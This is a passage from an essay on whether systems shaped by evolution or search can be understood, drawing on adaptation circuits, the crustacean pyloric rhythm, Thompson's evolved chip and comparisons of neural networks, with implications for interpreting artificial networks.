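Most wirings with a loop of the right general type do not adapt robustly. Ma and colleagues counted 11,070 wirings with a negative feedback loop and 2,916 with an incoherent feed-forward loop. Some have both, so 11,394 have at least one. Whether one of these wirings adapts robustly depends on how B behaves.

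### Why the output returns

A small model from Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, shows how a buffer works. With its parts relabelled, the model is

dC/dt = 0.4 · I/B − C

dB/dt = C − 0.5,

where I is the input, C the output and B the buffer, and d/dt means the rate of change. More input speeds up the production of C, and more B slows it down. B grows whenever C is above 0.5 and shrinks whenever C is below it.

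With an input of 0.2, the circuit rests at C = 0.5 and B = 0.16. If the input doubles to 0.4 and stays there, the production of C jumps from 0.5 to 1, so C rises and peaks at about 0.67. B grows while C is above 0.5, and this slows the production of C. The circuit can rest only when B stops changing, which happens at C = 0.5. By then B has doubled to 0.32. If the input rises to 1 instead, B ends at 0.8 and C still returns to 0.5. Engineers call this integral control, because B adds up the difference between the output and its set level over time. Thermostats and the cruise control in cars rely on feedback of this kind (Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler, 2009, *Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection*).

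A slight change to B spoils the result. Suppose B also decays in proportion to its own amount, so that

dB/dt = C − 3.125 · B.

With an input of 0.2, the circuit still rests at C = 0.5 and B = 0.16. When the input doubles, C settles at about 0.71. It would have risen to 1 if B had not changed, so the feedback limited the rise but did not cancel it. For exact adaptation, the rate at which B changes must not depend on B itself. In the simplest enzyme circuits, this is approximately true when both enzymes acting on B are saturated.

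In the feed-forward family, by contrast, B follows A. When the input doubles A, B also doubles, but a little later. If the output depends on the ratio A/B, it rises at first, then returns to its old level as B catches up.

*E. coli* uses the feedback design. Its buffer is the number of small chemical tags, called methyl groups, on its receptors. The enzyme CheR attaches tags at a constant rate because it is saturated, with only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes. Another enzyme, CheB, removes tags only from active receptors. The number of tags can therefore stay constant at only one level of receptor activity, where removal matches attachment. An attractant makes the receptors less active, which reduces tumbling. Tags then come off more slowly and accumulate, and because tags make receptors more active, activity recovers.

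Biocircuits compares this with a model in which CheB also removes tags from inactive receptors. With finely tuned enzyme concentrations, that model can adapt exactly to one change in attractant, but not to a different one. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, showed with simulations that no such tuning is needed when CheB removes tags only from active receptors. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this in living bacteria by varying the concentrations of the chemotaxis proteins. The steady rate of tumbling and the adaptation time changed a great deal, but the precision of adaptation did not. Similarly, changing the small model's constants can move the set level away from 0.5, but the output still returns to the new level after each change in input.

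### The theorem for networks of any size

An exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as circuits grow. Five enzymes have 25 possible links, which can be wired in about 850 billion ways. Important networks in a cell can involve hundreds or thousands of different proteins, as Araujo and Liotta (2023) note in *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures*. In their 2018 paper, they replaced the search with a proof.

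The idea is easiest to see with three parts, for which Ma and colleagues had already worked out the condition. Let f_B and f_C be the rates at which B and C change. The output returns exactly after a small change in input only if

(∂f_B/∂A)(∂f_C/∂B) − (∂f_B/∂B)(∂f_C/∂A) = 0.

Here ∂f_B/∂A is how much the rate of B changes when A changes slightly and everything else stays the same. The first product describes the indirect path from A through B to C. The second is the direct effect of A on C multiplied by the effect of B on its own rate. The difference between the products is zero in both families. In the feedback family, where B has no effect on its own rate, both products are zero. In the feed-forward family, they are equal but not zero because B stays in proportion to A.

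For a network of n parts, the condition uses the full table of such effects, called the Jacobian. The table's determinant must not be zero, but deleting the input's row and the output's column must make it zero. The smaller table's determinant is a sum of up to (n − 1)! terms, which is 362,880 for ten parts and about 9 × 10³⁰ for thirty. Araujo and Liotta grouped these terms by the routes a signal can take from input to output. They proved that, for a network of any size, the terms can cancel without tuned parameters in only two ways.

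Every network with robust, exact adaptation therefore divides into modules of two types. An opposer module is a feedback structure with at least one part that, like the buffer, has no effect on its own rate at the steady state. A balancer module has two or more parallel routes that split and then meet again, where their effects cancel. Each route from input to output must have a module that deals with it. A network can contain any number of modules, and the circuits that Ma and colleagues found are the simplest cases. A network that combines both types needs at least five parts, so a search among three-part circuits could not have found one.

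This is a full decomposition, because each module has its own role in making the network adapt and meets its own condition independently of the others, much as each dial clicks separately in Simon's example of the defective safe. But a wiring diagram may not be enough to identify the modules. Araujo and Liotta describe one network that can adapt in two ways. If one part has the right reaction rates to be a buffer, the network consists of an opposer module followed by a balancer module. If a different part is the buffer, the whole network is a single opposer module. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, since a network with the right modules may oscillate instead of settling down.

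### Whether chemistry or the task did the narrowing

The two families follow from the requirement to adapt, not from the chemistry of enzymes. The condition above holds whatever formulas describe the reactions. Ma and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the Michaelis–Menten formula with simpler rate laws, or made the enzymes cooperative, so that they responded more steeply to concentration. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* (2017), a study of circuits in which proteins switch genes on and off, found the same two families. An earlier computer simulation of evolution, which began with random gene networks and selected those that adapted best, also found them.

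Chemistry does affect which wirings within a family work. In gene circuits, each protein decays in proportion to its own amount, which is exactly what spoiled the buffer in the example above. A cell can compensate if B also promotes its own production, for example with

dB/dt = B · (C − 0.5),

which again lets the circuit rest only at C = 0.5. According to *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation*, the feedback family needs such a self-activating loop in gene circuits, whereas in enzyme circuits it is optional.

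Chemistry may also influence which circuit family cells use. Feed-forward circuits performed better in Ma and colleagues' simulations, yet in 2009 they knew of no clear case of a living system using one to adapt well. They suggested that cooperative enzymes might partly explain this, because cooperativity helps a buffer but makes it harder to keep B in proportion to A. The figure of 395 therefore depends on their enzymes, thresholds and sampling. Artyukhin and colleagues estimated that the samples covered less than 4 per cent of the possible parameter values.

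Adapting to a lasting signal involves several requirements, and some exclude many more circuits than others. *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus* (2016) includes a theorem that any network whose output rises and then falls while its input only rises must contain a negative feedback loop or an incoherent feed-forward loop. That excludes little, since 71 per cent of the three-enzyme wirings have at least one of them. Most of the narrowing comes from requiring the output to return precisely to its original level, and to do so without finely tuned parameters. The amounts of proteins vary even between neighbouring cells of the same type, and this physical condition helps to explain why cells need circuits that work without fine tuning, even though chemistry does not determine the two families.

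If requiring a particular behaviour can narrow the possible biochemical circuits this much, a well-defined task may narrow the possible artificial networks in the same way. The theorem would apply directly to an artificial network whose units change smoothly over time and settle to a steady state. But a trained network has less need for this robustness. Its weights stay exactly where training left them, so it could adapt through a precise coincidence between weights that no cell could maintain. Training it with random disturbances to the weights might make such solutions less likely.

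Finding a buffer in an artificial network would also require knowing where to look. Araujo and Liotta allow a part of a network to be a mathematical function of several molecules, and the buffer in *E. coli* is a total over many receptors. In an artificial network, it might similarly be a direction across many neurons. Adaptation is also an unusually strict requirement. Networks can solve even a task as simple as adding numbers on a clock face in different ways, and much of what a language model does has no comparably exact definition.

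### Alon's design principles and the selection objection

John Wentworth (2019), in *Book Review*, argues more broadly that evolution produces systems people can understand. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used to see no reason to expect intelligible structure in organisms or deep neural networks, since nobody had designed either to be understood. He changed his mind largely because of *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon. Alon argues that evolution makes random changes but keeps arriving at the same small set of circuit elements, because only certain designs perform the functions cells need.

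Alon examined a network of 424 nodes and 519 connections that controls genes in *E. coli*. A random network of that size would have about 1.2 nodes that regulate themselves, but the real one has 40. It also has 42 feed-forward loops, compared with about 1.7 in a random network. Feed-forward loops come in eight types, depending on which links activate and which repress, and two of these types account for 80 per cent of the loops in the real network.

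These counts show that the network is not random, but a system can be far from random and still be impossible to understand. Alon's explanations of particular circuits are better evidence. In some signalling systems, for example, the same receptor both activates and deactivates a molecule inside the cell, which looks wasteful. Let x be the active fraction of the molecule, R the number of receptors, and a and d the rates of activation and deactivation per receptor, which depend on the external signal. Then

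dx/dt = R · (a · (1 − x) − d · x),

and x settles at a/(a + d). R has dropped out, so a cell that happens to have 20 per cent more receptors still measures the signal correctly. Once biologists know that the reading has to be reliable, the apparent waste makes sense. Wentworth gives similar examples for the recognition of molecules, adaptation and the laying out of body plans, where only a few designs work robustly and those are the designs that organisms use.

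One objection is that a textbook is a biased sample, because it covers the mechanisms that researchers understand and leaves out those that nobody has worked out, such as the ones behind a mathematician's creativity. The same bias may affect the data on a single organism. Loops and complicated connections are harder to detect, so the known part of a gene network may be simpler than the whole.

Wentworth replied that biologists will always have some systems they don't yet understand, and that this doesn't make those systems opaque. As with alien concepts, understanding a system proves that it is intelligible, while failing to understand it is only evidence that it is opaque, and the strength of that evidence depends on who tried and how hard. He accepts that some systems are opaque, such as those in cryptography, but says he has often called systems in various fields hopelessly opaque and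 usually turned out to be wrong. He acknowledges that these are general reasons for optimism, not based on any account of what makes a system intelligible.

The reply shows that the unsolved cases are weak evidence of opacity, but the textbook still isn't a fair sample. Wentworth's record has a similar bias, because he could find out he was wrong only about systems that somebody later understood. Ma and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing every wiring of three enzymes, including many that no biologist had studied. The robust ones still fell into two intelligible families. But they chose a function that is easy to define and measure, so their result supports Alon's claim for functions like adaptation. It doesn't show how many of the things that cells and brains do are like that.

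### Two models of a cell-death switch

Requiring robustness can also help biologists choose between rival mechanisms, as in the cell-death switch that Green and Jones discuss. The switch acts through two proteins, Bax and Bak, which kill the cell by making the outer membrane of its mitochondria leaky. Cells have to control the switch closely because too much cell death contributes to nerve degeneration and too little contributes to cancer. The two rival models differ over whether the proteins that promote cell death activate Bax and Bak directly.

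In the comparison of the two models, a working switch had to meet four requirements. Its response had to grow increasingly steep as the death signal got stronger. Bax activity had to be below some threshold in a healthy cell and above it when the signal was present. Protective proteins had to be able to bring the activity back below the threshold, and small disturbances could not set off the switch in a healthy cell. The direct model met all four requirements about ten times as often as the indirect one. Other researchers later proposed hybrids of the two models and argued that the same kind of test counts against them.

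This is weaker evidence than the result on adaptation. Both models of cell death can produce a working switch, whereas no circuit outside the two families can adapt exactly without fine tuning. The indirect model worked for only about 1 per cent of parameter sets, but that is ten times the rate that Ma and colleagues required of a robust circuit. The comparison is rough because their test and parameter ranges were different, but it suggests that whether a circuit counts as robust depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose.

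Evolution can also keep and improve a rare combination of a cell's parameters that works, so a tenfold difference in how often random combinations succeed does not necessarily make the direct model ten times as likely to be true.

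## How many different nerve circuits produce the same stomach rhythm in crustaceans

In crabs and lobsters, about a dozen neurons generate the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of nerve signals that aids digestion by driving muscles in the rear part of the stomach. Biologists know these neurons and their connections well enough to ask how many different settings of the circuit would produce the same rhythm, and to check which settings real animals have.

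The neurons that produce the rhythm belong to the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach's movements. They fire in bursts, always in the same order. The two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons burst first, then the single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron, then the five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. In lobsters the cycle takes about a second and a half. Another neuron, the anterior burster (AB), is electrically connected to the PD neurons, and these three cells set the pace.

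Inhibition sets the order in which the neurons fire. AB and PD burst without any input, and each burst silences LP and PY. When the inhibition stops, LP and PY rebound and fire their own bursts. LP rebounds first, partly because most of its inhibition comes through AB's fast synapses (chemical connections between neurons), while PY's comes mainly through PD's slow ones. LP and PY also inhibit each other, and LP inhibits the PD neurons.

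Few nerve circuits are as well mapped as the one that produces the crustacean stomach rhythm. Researchers can recognise the same types of neuron in every animal, and they have worked out which types connect and which chemical messenger each connection uses. The rhythm is so regular that they can easily tell when a change to the circuit has disrupted it.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

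In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with three model cells. One stood for AB and the PD neurons together, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. Each cell had eight electrical currents through its membrane, based on recordings from lobster neurons. Seven synapses connected the cells, and the current through each synapse was

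I = g · s · (V − E).

Here V is the voltage of the receiving neuron, E is the voltage at which the current reverses direction, s is how active the synapse is at that moment, and the conductance g is the synapse's strength. The membrane currents also depend on conductances, which reflect how many ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) the neuron has. Prinz and colleagues changed only the conductances between versions, so every version has the same physics of membranes and ions.

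They used five versions of the pacemaker cell, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like real neurons isolated from the circuit. Two of the pacemakers differ fourfold in their sodium conductance and twofold in one of their potassium conductances, yet one bursts every 1.46 seconds and the other every 1.49. The synapses ranged from absent to strong enough to hold the receiving cell close to E. Four of them had five possible strengths and the three onto PY had six, which gives

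5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits.

In 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20 per cent, the cells burst in the right order. In the others, some cells stayed silent, fired without pause, burst irregularly or burst in the wrong order. Prinz and colleagues compared the rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters. They called a rhythm realistic if each of 15 features, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, lay within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters. 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, met this test.

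The realistic circuits had very different settings. All 150 combinations of model neurons could produce a realistic rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak or absent, and it is also weak in real animals.

Prinz and colleagues also applied a stricter requirement. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm, and for each one kept only the circuits that came within 10 per cent of it on all 15 features. This left 534, 633 and 207 circuits respectively. Surprisingly, most synapses still covered the whole range of strengths, although each speed needed particular pacemaker cells.

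The 2.2 per cent figure depends on which values the researchers chose to test. The model is also simplified, leaving out two types of neuron and ignoring the neurons' shapes. Real circuits must also keep working when chemicals in the animal's body alter their neurons and synapses, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that this requirement could rule out more settings. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether researchers can use a database of models to determine how real circuits are built.

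### Differences between animals

Measurements support the main prediction, that healthy animals can have quite different settings. In the crab's LP neuron, three potassium currents differ two- to fourfold between individuals. A review, *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, gives a range of two- to sixfold for many channels and cell types in the stomach and heart circuits. As evidence that the variation isn't just measurement error, it reports that the amount of RNA for one channel differs three- to fourfold between crabs but matches closely in the two PD neurons of the same crab.

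Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009), in *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, measured RNA for eight ion channels in large neurons of the crab heart. The amounts varied three- to ninefold, but the levels of many pairs of channels were correlated, as you would expect if a neuron can make up for more of one channel by changing the amount of another.

Because one conductance can compensate for another, averages across animals are misleading. Suppose a neuron works only if the product of two conductances is 4. One animal might have the values 1 and 4, and another 4 and 1. A neuron with the average values, 2.5 and 2.5, wouldn't work, because their product is 6.25.

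Neurons of the same type also differ in shape. *When complex neuronal structures may not matter* (Otopalik, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) examined another neuron in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion. Its branch lengths varied between animals, with a standard deviation of 40 per cent of the average. But when the researchers applied a chemical messenger at different places on one neuron, a key electrical measure of the response varied by only about 4 per cent. Signals spread so well through the neuron that the branches' exact layout hardly matters.

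### What energy and heat reveal

In *Energy efficient network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Deistler, Macke and Gonçalves (2021) examined energy use, which Prinz and colleagues had not considered, in a model of the crab's pyloric circuit. They used machine learning to find settings that reproduced recorded activity, and found that circuits with similar activity could use very different amounts of energy. Keeping only the efficient circuits narrowed the range of settings, but widely different settings could still be both efficient and robust to changes in temperature.

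The first premise of the argument from physical law therefore holds for this circuit, but limited energy still leaves many possible sets of conductances.

Heat can reveal differences between circuits that look alike under normal conditions. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* (2023) describes experiments that cooled and heated the stomach's nervous system in two species of crab. The rhythm stayed regular over a range of about 30°C, but beyond that it became intermittent and eventually stopped. Individual animals respond differently to heat and to changes in acidity. According to *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* (2019), researchers think this is because their neurons have different conductances.

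Researchers can also expose hidden differences by injecting current into a neuron. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) explains that this can shift the timing of the bursts, revealing how strongly particular neurons are connected. A biologist who knows only the wiring and the normal rhythm can therefore predict the order of the bursts, but not the temperature at which a particular crab's rhythm will fail.

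### Sloppy parameters

Many models in biology behave almost the same over a huge range of settings, as long as the settings change together in the right way. For example, suppose a cell makes a protein at rate a, and the protein breaks down at a rate of b times the amount present. The amount settles at a/b. Doubling both a and b leaves that amount unchanged, although the cell reaches it sooner.

Let u and v be the changes in the natural logarithms of a and b, and suppose the resulting change in the model's behaviour is

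χ² = (u − v)² + 0.0001 · (u + v)².

The first term is large if the ratio a/b changes. The second term gives little weight to changes in speed. If we accept any behaviour with χ² up to 0.01, a/b can rise by only about 10 per cent when u + v is zero, but both rates can rise together by a factor of about 150. On a graph of u against v, the acceptable settings fill an ellipse a hundred times as long as it is wide. Its narrow direction is called stiff and its long direction sloppy.

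In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues looked for this pattern in 17 published models of processes such as metabolism, daily rhythms and cell signalling. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. With so many parameters, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid with one axis per parameter. The length of each axis is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of χ². The larger λ is, the more sensitive the behaviour is to changes in that direction.

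All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest λ was more than a million times the smallest, so the longest axis was more than a thousand times the shortest. The λs in between were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear boundary between the parameter combinations that matter and those that don't.

A sloppy model can make good predictions even if its parameters are almost unknown. Researchers had fitted one of the 17 models, which describes how rat cells respond to growth factors, to 68 data points. Each of its 48 parameters remained uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but the model still made precise predictions about interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. Measuring parameters one at a time can be much less useful than fitting the whole model to data. In the protein example, if separate measurements of a and b could each be wrong by a factor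 of two, the predicted amount could be wrong by a factor of four.

Physicists have also found sloppiness in models of the forces between atoms, so it is not unique to living things. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the stiff directions often mix many different parameters, which means that sloppiness doesn't divide the system into meaningful parts.

The variety of circuits that produce the pyloric rhythm doesn't depend on the details of real membranes, because simplified neurons without individual ion channels can also produce the rhythm in many ways. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a small collection of such circuits, which researchers evolved by computer until their bursts had realistic timing. Across the collection, seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

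### Why biologists can still explain the circuit

Prinz and colleagues found 452,516 realistic circuits, but it is reasonable to count circuits as one mechanism with different settings if they have the same neurons and connections and differ only in their conductances. Some of the realistic circuits, however, lack one or more synapses altogether. Their wiring is therefore different, which shows that membrane physics does not fully determine even the wiring.

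Real animals have the same parts connected in the same way, which makes the circuit understandable. The pacemaker inhibits LP and PY, and LP rebounds first. This explanation applies to animals with very different conductances, and it also predicts the effects of changing the circuit. In two of the simulated circuits, LP received mostly slow inhibition and PY mostly fast inhibition, and PY burst before LP, as predicted.

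The crab's stomach circuit shows that people can understand a circuit without knowing its exact settings if they know its parts. This is less reassuring for artificial networks, where researchers know every setting but not which parts are meaningful.

### Nicholson's objection

In *Is the cell really a machine?* (2019), the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson argues that physics makes cells unlike machines, and so harder to divide into neat parts. In his account, a machine has a fixed set of parts and a plan for assembling them. Its operation is tightly constrained, it follows the same steps in every cycle, and people can stop it and examine its parts without destroying it. A cell, by contrast, must constantly take in energy and matter to keep its structure, and random thermal motion jostles its molecules.

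The Golgi complex, which helps transport proteins out of the cell, lasts only because the molecules entering it balance those leaving, although it looks like a fixed structure under a microscope. It breaks up into small sacs if biologists block the flow into it, and swells if they block the flow out.

Nicholson also objects to diagrams that show a cell's signalling pathways as electronic circuits. Proteins meet by chance rather than through wires, often interact with many partners, and can form different networks in different cells or at different times. In *On being the right size, revisited* (2020), he reproduces a diagram of the known interactions between just four signalling pathways, and it is too tangled to read. In Simon's terms, such pathways may not be nearly decomposable, because the interactions between them are too strong to ignore. Physical law would then be one reason biology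 is hard to explain, contrary to the argument's second premise.

By Nicholson's criteria, a trained network is much more like a machine than a cell is. Networks are still hard to explain, which suggests that being machine-like is not enough to make a system understandable.

Nicholson's objection is stronger when fewer molecules are involved. If each of N molecules is active half the time, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the number active is 1/√N of the average, which is 50 per cent for four molecules and 1 per cent for ten thousand. A cell has only one or two copies of a given gene, and Nicholson notes that even genetically identical cells in the same conditions differ in how they use their genes. Larger parts can be much steadier than their molecules. *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity* (2010) points out that neurons in the pyloric circuit constantly replace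 their ion channels, yet researchers can still identify each neuron by its shape, connections and activity.

### The mechanists' reply

Philosophers who defend mechanistic explanation had already accepted many of these facts. Levy and Bechtel (2016), in *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, agree that the standard examples of biological mechanisms look too much like machines. They argue that biologists can still explain a mechanism by its parts and what those parts do, even when the parts change, the connections shift, the boundaries are unclear, or the mechanism exists only briefly.

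One example is the daily clock of cyanobacteria, which depends on the proteins KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. In each cycle, KaiA first binds to KaiC and helps it gain phosphate groups. Later KaiB binds to KaiC, KaiA moves over to KaiB, and KaiC starts losing its phosphates. The connections between the proteins change as the clock runs, but biologists can describe these changes and include them in the explanation.

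Levy and Bechtel also point out that the working part of a mechanism is often a large collection of molecules. A nerve impulse, for example, depends on the concentrations of sodium and potassium ions inside and outside the cell. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained much about the impulse without knowing the structures of the molecules that let these ions through. Such an explanation can still hold if individual molecules are replaced.

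This is a good answer to the claim that cells have no mechanisms, but it makes cells harder to divide cleanly into parts. Mechanisms share components, so biologists have to decide where one ends and another begins, and their explanations are often only approximate. The right division can also change with the conditions. Levy and Bechtel describe an experiment on 418 yeast genes that found 1,905 interactions between them under normal conditions and 2,297 when the researchers added a DNA-damaging chemical. Most of these interactions appeared in only one of the two conditions, so a map of the undisturbed cell would have missed much of how it responds to damage.

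## Circuits and images evolved by computer

An ordinary computer chip has a fixed set of parts and a plan for connecting them, so it fits Nicholson's description of a machine much better than a cell does. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a process modelled on natural selection to find a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit did its task almost perfectly, but three years later Thompson couldn't explain exactly how it worked.

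### A circuit that nobody designed

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small components called cells. A computer can change the cells' functions and connections at any time. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes using a ten-by-ten corner of the grid. Each cell can perform any logical operation on two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 ones and zeros sets up all 100 cells, so there are about 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

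The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and a steady 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A cell on the chip responds within about five nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

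Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of high-ranking strings, often combining parts of two parents, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. Earlier searches had failed when the score depended only on whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1. Like Simon's watchmakers, the search needed a way to preserve partial success.

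None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared at about generation 4,100. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The experiment lasted two to three weeks, mostly because each circuit took five seconds to test.

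To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many of them as possible at constant values without harming the circuit's performance. That left 32 cells, some of which had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant could add stray pulses or a short delay. In one case it severely disrupted the circuit, although no other part of the circuit received the result of that cell's operation. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

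The circuit worked across the temperature range of about 10°C in which the search had taken place. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to zero. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. Without a clock, the circuit could keep time only through the electrical properties of its parts, which change with temperature.

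The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. It performed about 7 per cent worse in a different region of the same chip, and also did worse on another chip of the same model. A further 100 generations of evolution in the new region restored perfect performance.

### What Thompson and Layzell explained

By 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell had explained much of the circuit. They first drew it as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C, with several feedback loops. In some gates, a certain value at one input fixes the output, whatever the other inputs are. An OR gate, for example, gives 1 whenever either input is 1. Such gates allow a high input to the circuit to break every loop in A and B, so both parts settle within 20 nanoseconds. Part C is a loop that holds the output steady.

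Thompson and Layzell then found that the circuit responds to the length of a single pulse. The input stays high for 50 microseconds in each cycle of the 10 kHz tone and 500 microseconds in each cycle of the 1 kHz tone. The output takes the right value within 0.2 microseconds after the pulse ends. But all three parts are static during the pulse, so nothing in the circuit seemed to be timing it.

The researchers looked for hidden activity by measuring power consumption, probing internal signals and building a detector on the chip for very brief signals. They found none. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced its behaviour.

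A clue came from the first of the circuit's ancestors to respond to frequency, which oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Part A of the final circuit behaves similarly, and parts B and C convert the difference in its first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation into a steady output. This works only if the signals from A arrive with the right delays. The unconnected cells are on or next to the paths of those signals, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

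Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the length of the pulse changes the state in which part A begins to oscillate. They guessed that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip during the pulse. They had divided the circuit into parts with separate roles and understood how two of them worked. Although they did not know the physical basis of the circuit's timing, they could conclude that it was unlikely to go wrong after running for a long time, because every high input resets it.

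Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Layzell and another researcher, Bird, had similar difficulty explaining oscillators they had evolved.

### Physical law and engineers' rules

Thompson's circuit obeyed the same physics as any other chip, but it didn't follow the rules engineers use to keep circuits understandable. Under these rules, as Thompson describes them, engineers divide a system into parts they can understand individually, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. In Simon's terms, this makes the system nearly decomposable.

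Timing is one of the most important restrictions in digital chips. The voltages in a cell vary continuously, but if feedback acts only at the ticks of a clock, each voltage has time to settle at high or low before other cells use it. Engineers can then ignore the voltages in between and treat the circuit as ones and zeros. Thompson's search had no such restriction, so it could use any effect the silicon allowed, including effects that don't appear in a circuit diagram.

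In Green and Jones's terms, the engineers' rules are formal constraints. Without them, Thompson and Layzell had more possible physical mechanisms to consider. Thompson notes that an engineer designing such a circuit on paper would need equations for the detailed interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Pauling's problem was easier because bond lengths and angles vary little between molecules, whereas the behaviour of Thompson's cells depended on what was next to them. Physical constraints alone are therefore not enough to make a system understandable.

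An artificial network is easier to study than Thompson's chip in one respect, because its weights and input completely determine its output, so stray charge can't carry part of the computation. But like the chip, it comes from a search that scores only behaviour, and the score doesn't directly reward a division into separate parts unless researchers add a term that does.

### A microprocessor with a known design

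When researchers fail to find meaningful parts in a system, either the system has none or their methods are too weak. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip whose organisation engineers fully understand.

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to simulate the chip running video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if they were an animal's behaviours, and recorded the activity of every transistor.

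Engineers explain the processor as a hierarchy. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction controls registers, which store numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful method would have led Jonas and Kording towards this description.

The researchers first disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to the brain. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. A further 186 each stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors help perform simple operations, such as addition, that any program might use, so it would be wrong to call some of them *Donkey Kong* transistors.

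Other methods also produced results that were misleading or hard to interpret. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

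The most successful method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of these matched the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but finding them reveals little about how the processor carries out an instruction.

A system can therefore have a clear decomposition that researchers fail to find even with complete data. Jonas and Kording attribute the failure to their methods rather than the chip. They think they would have learned more if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, or if they had known from theory to look for adders. Their test was also limited because they simulated only the first ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, and used standard methods in a simple way.

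Thompson and Layzell arguably learned more about their strange circuit than Jonas and Kording's methods revealed about a conventional one. Thompson and Layzell had far fewer components to study, but they also proposed specific mechanisms and devised experiments to test each one.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Thompson's circuit and the microprocessor do different jobs, so it is hard to tell how much their histories affect our ability to explain them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares neural networks that produce almost exactly the same output but came from different kinds of search.

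Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. A small network drew each image, and the site's software randomly changed the networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Users could publish their images for others to continue breeding. The site had no overall target, and people often changed their minds about what they were making when something interesting appeared.

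Each network takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point. Researchers can plot any neuron's activation at every point, which gives a picture of everything that neuron does. This isn't possible for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

Kumar and colleagues chose images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder. They rewrote each evolved network in ordinary layers, without changing what it computed. For each image, they then trained a second network with the same layers and types of neuron, starting from random weights and using gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel. After 100,000 steps, this network drew a nearly identical image.

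The two networks' internal pictures are very different. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network has only 24 distinct activation patterns. In the trained network, no layer before the output is symmetric, and many neurons show fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull.

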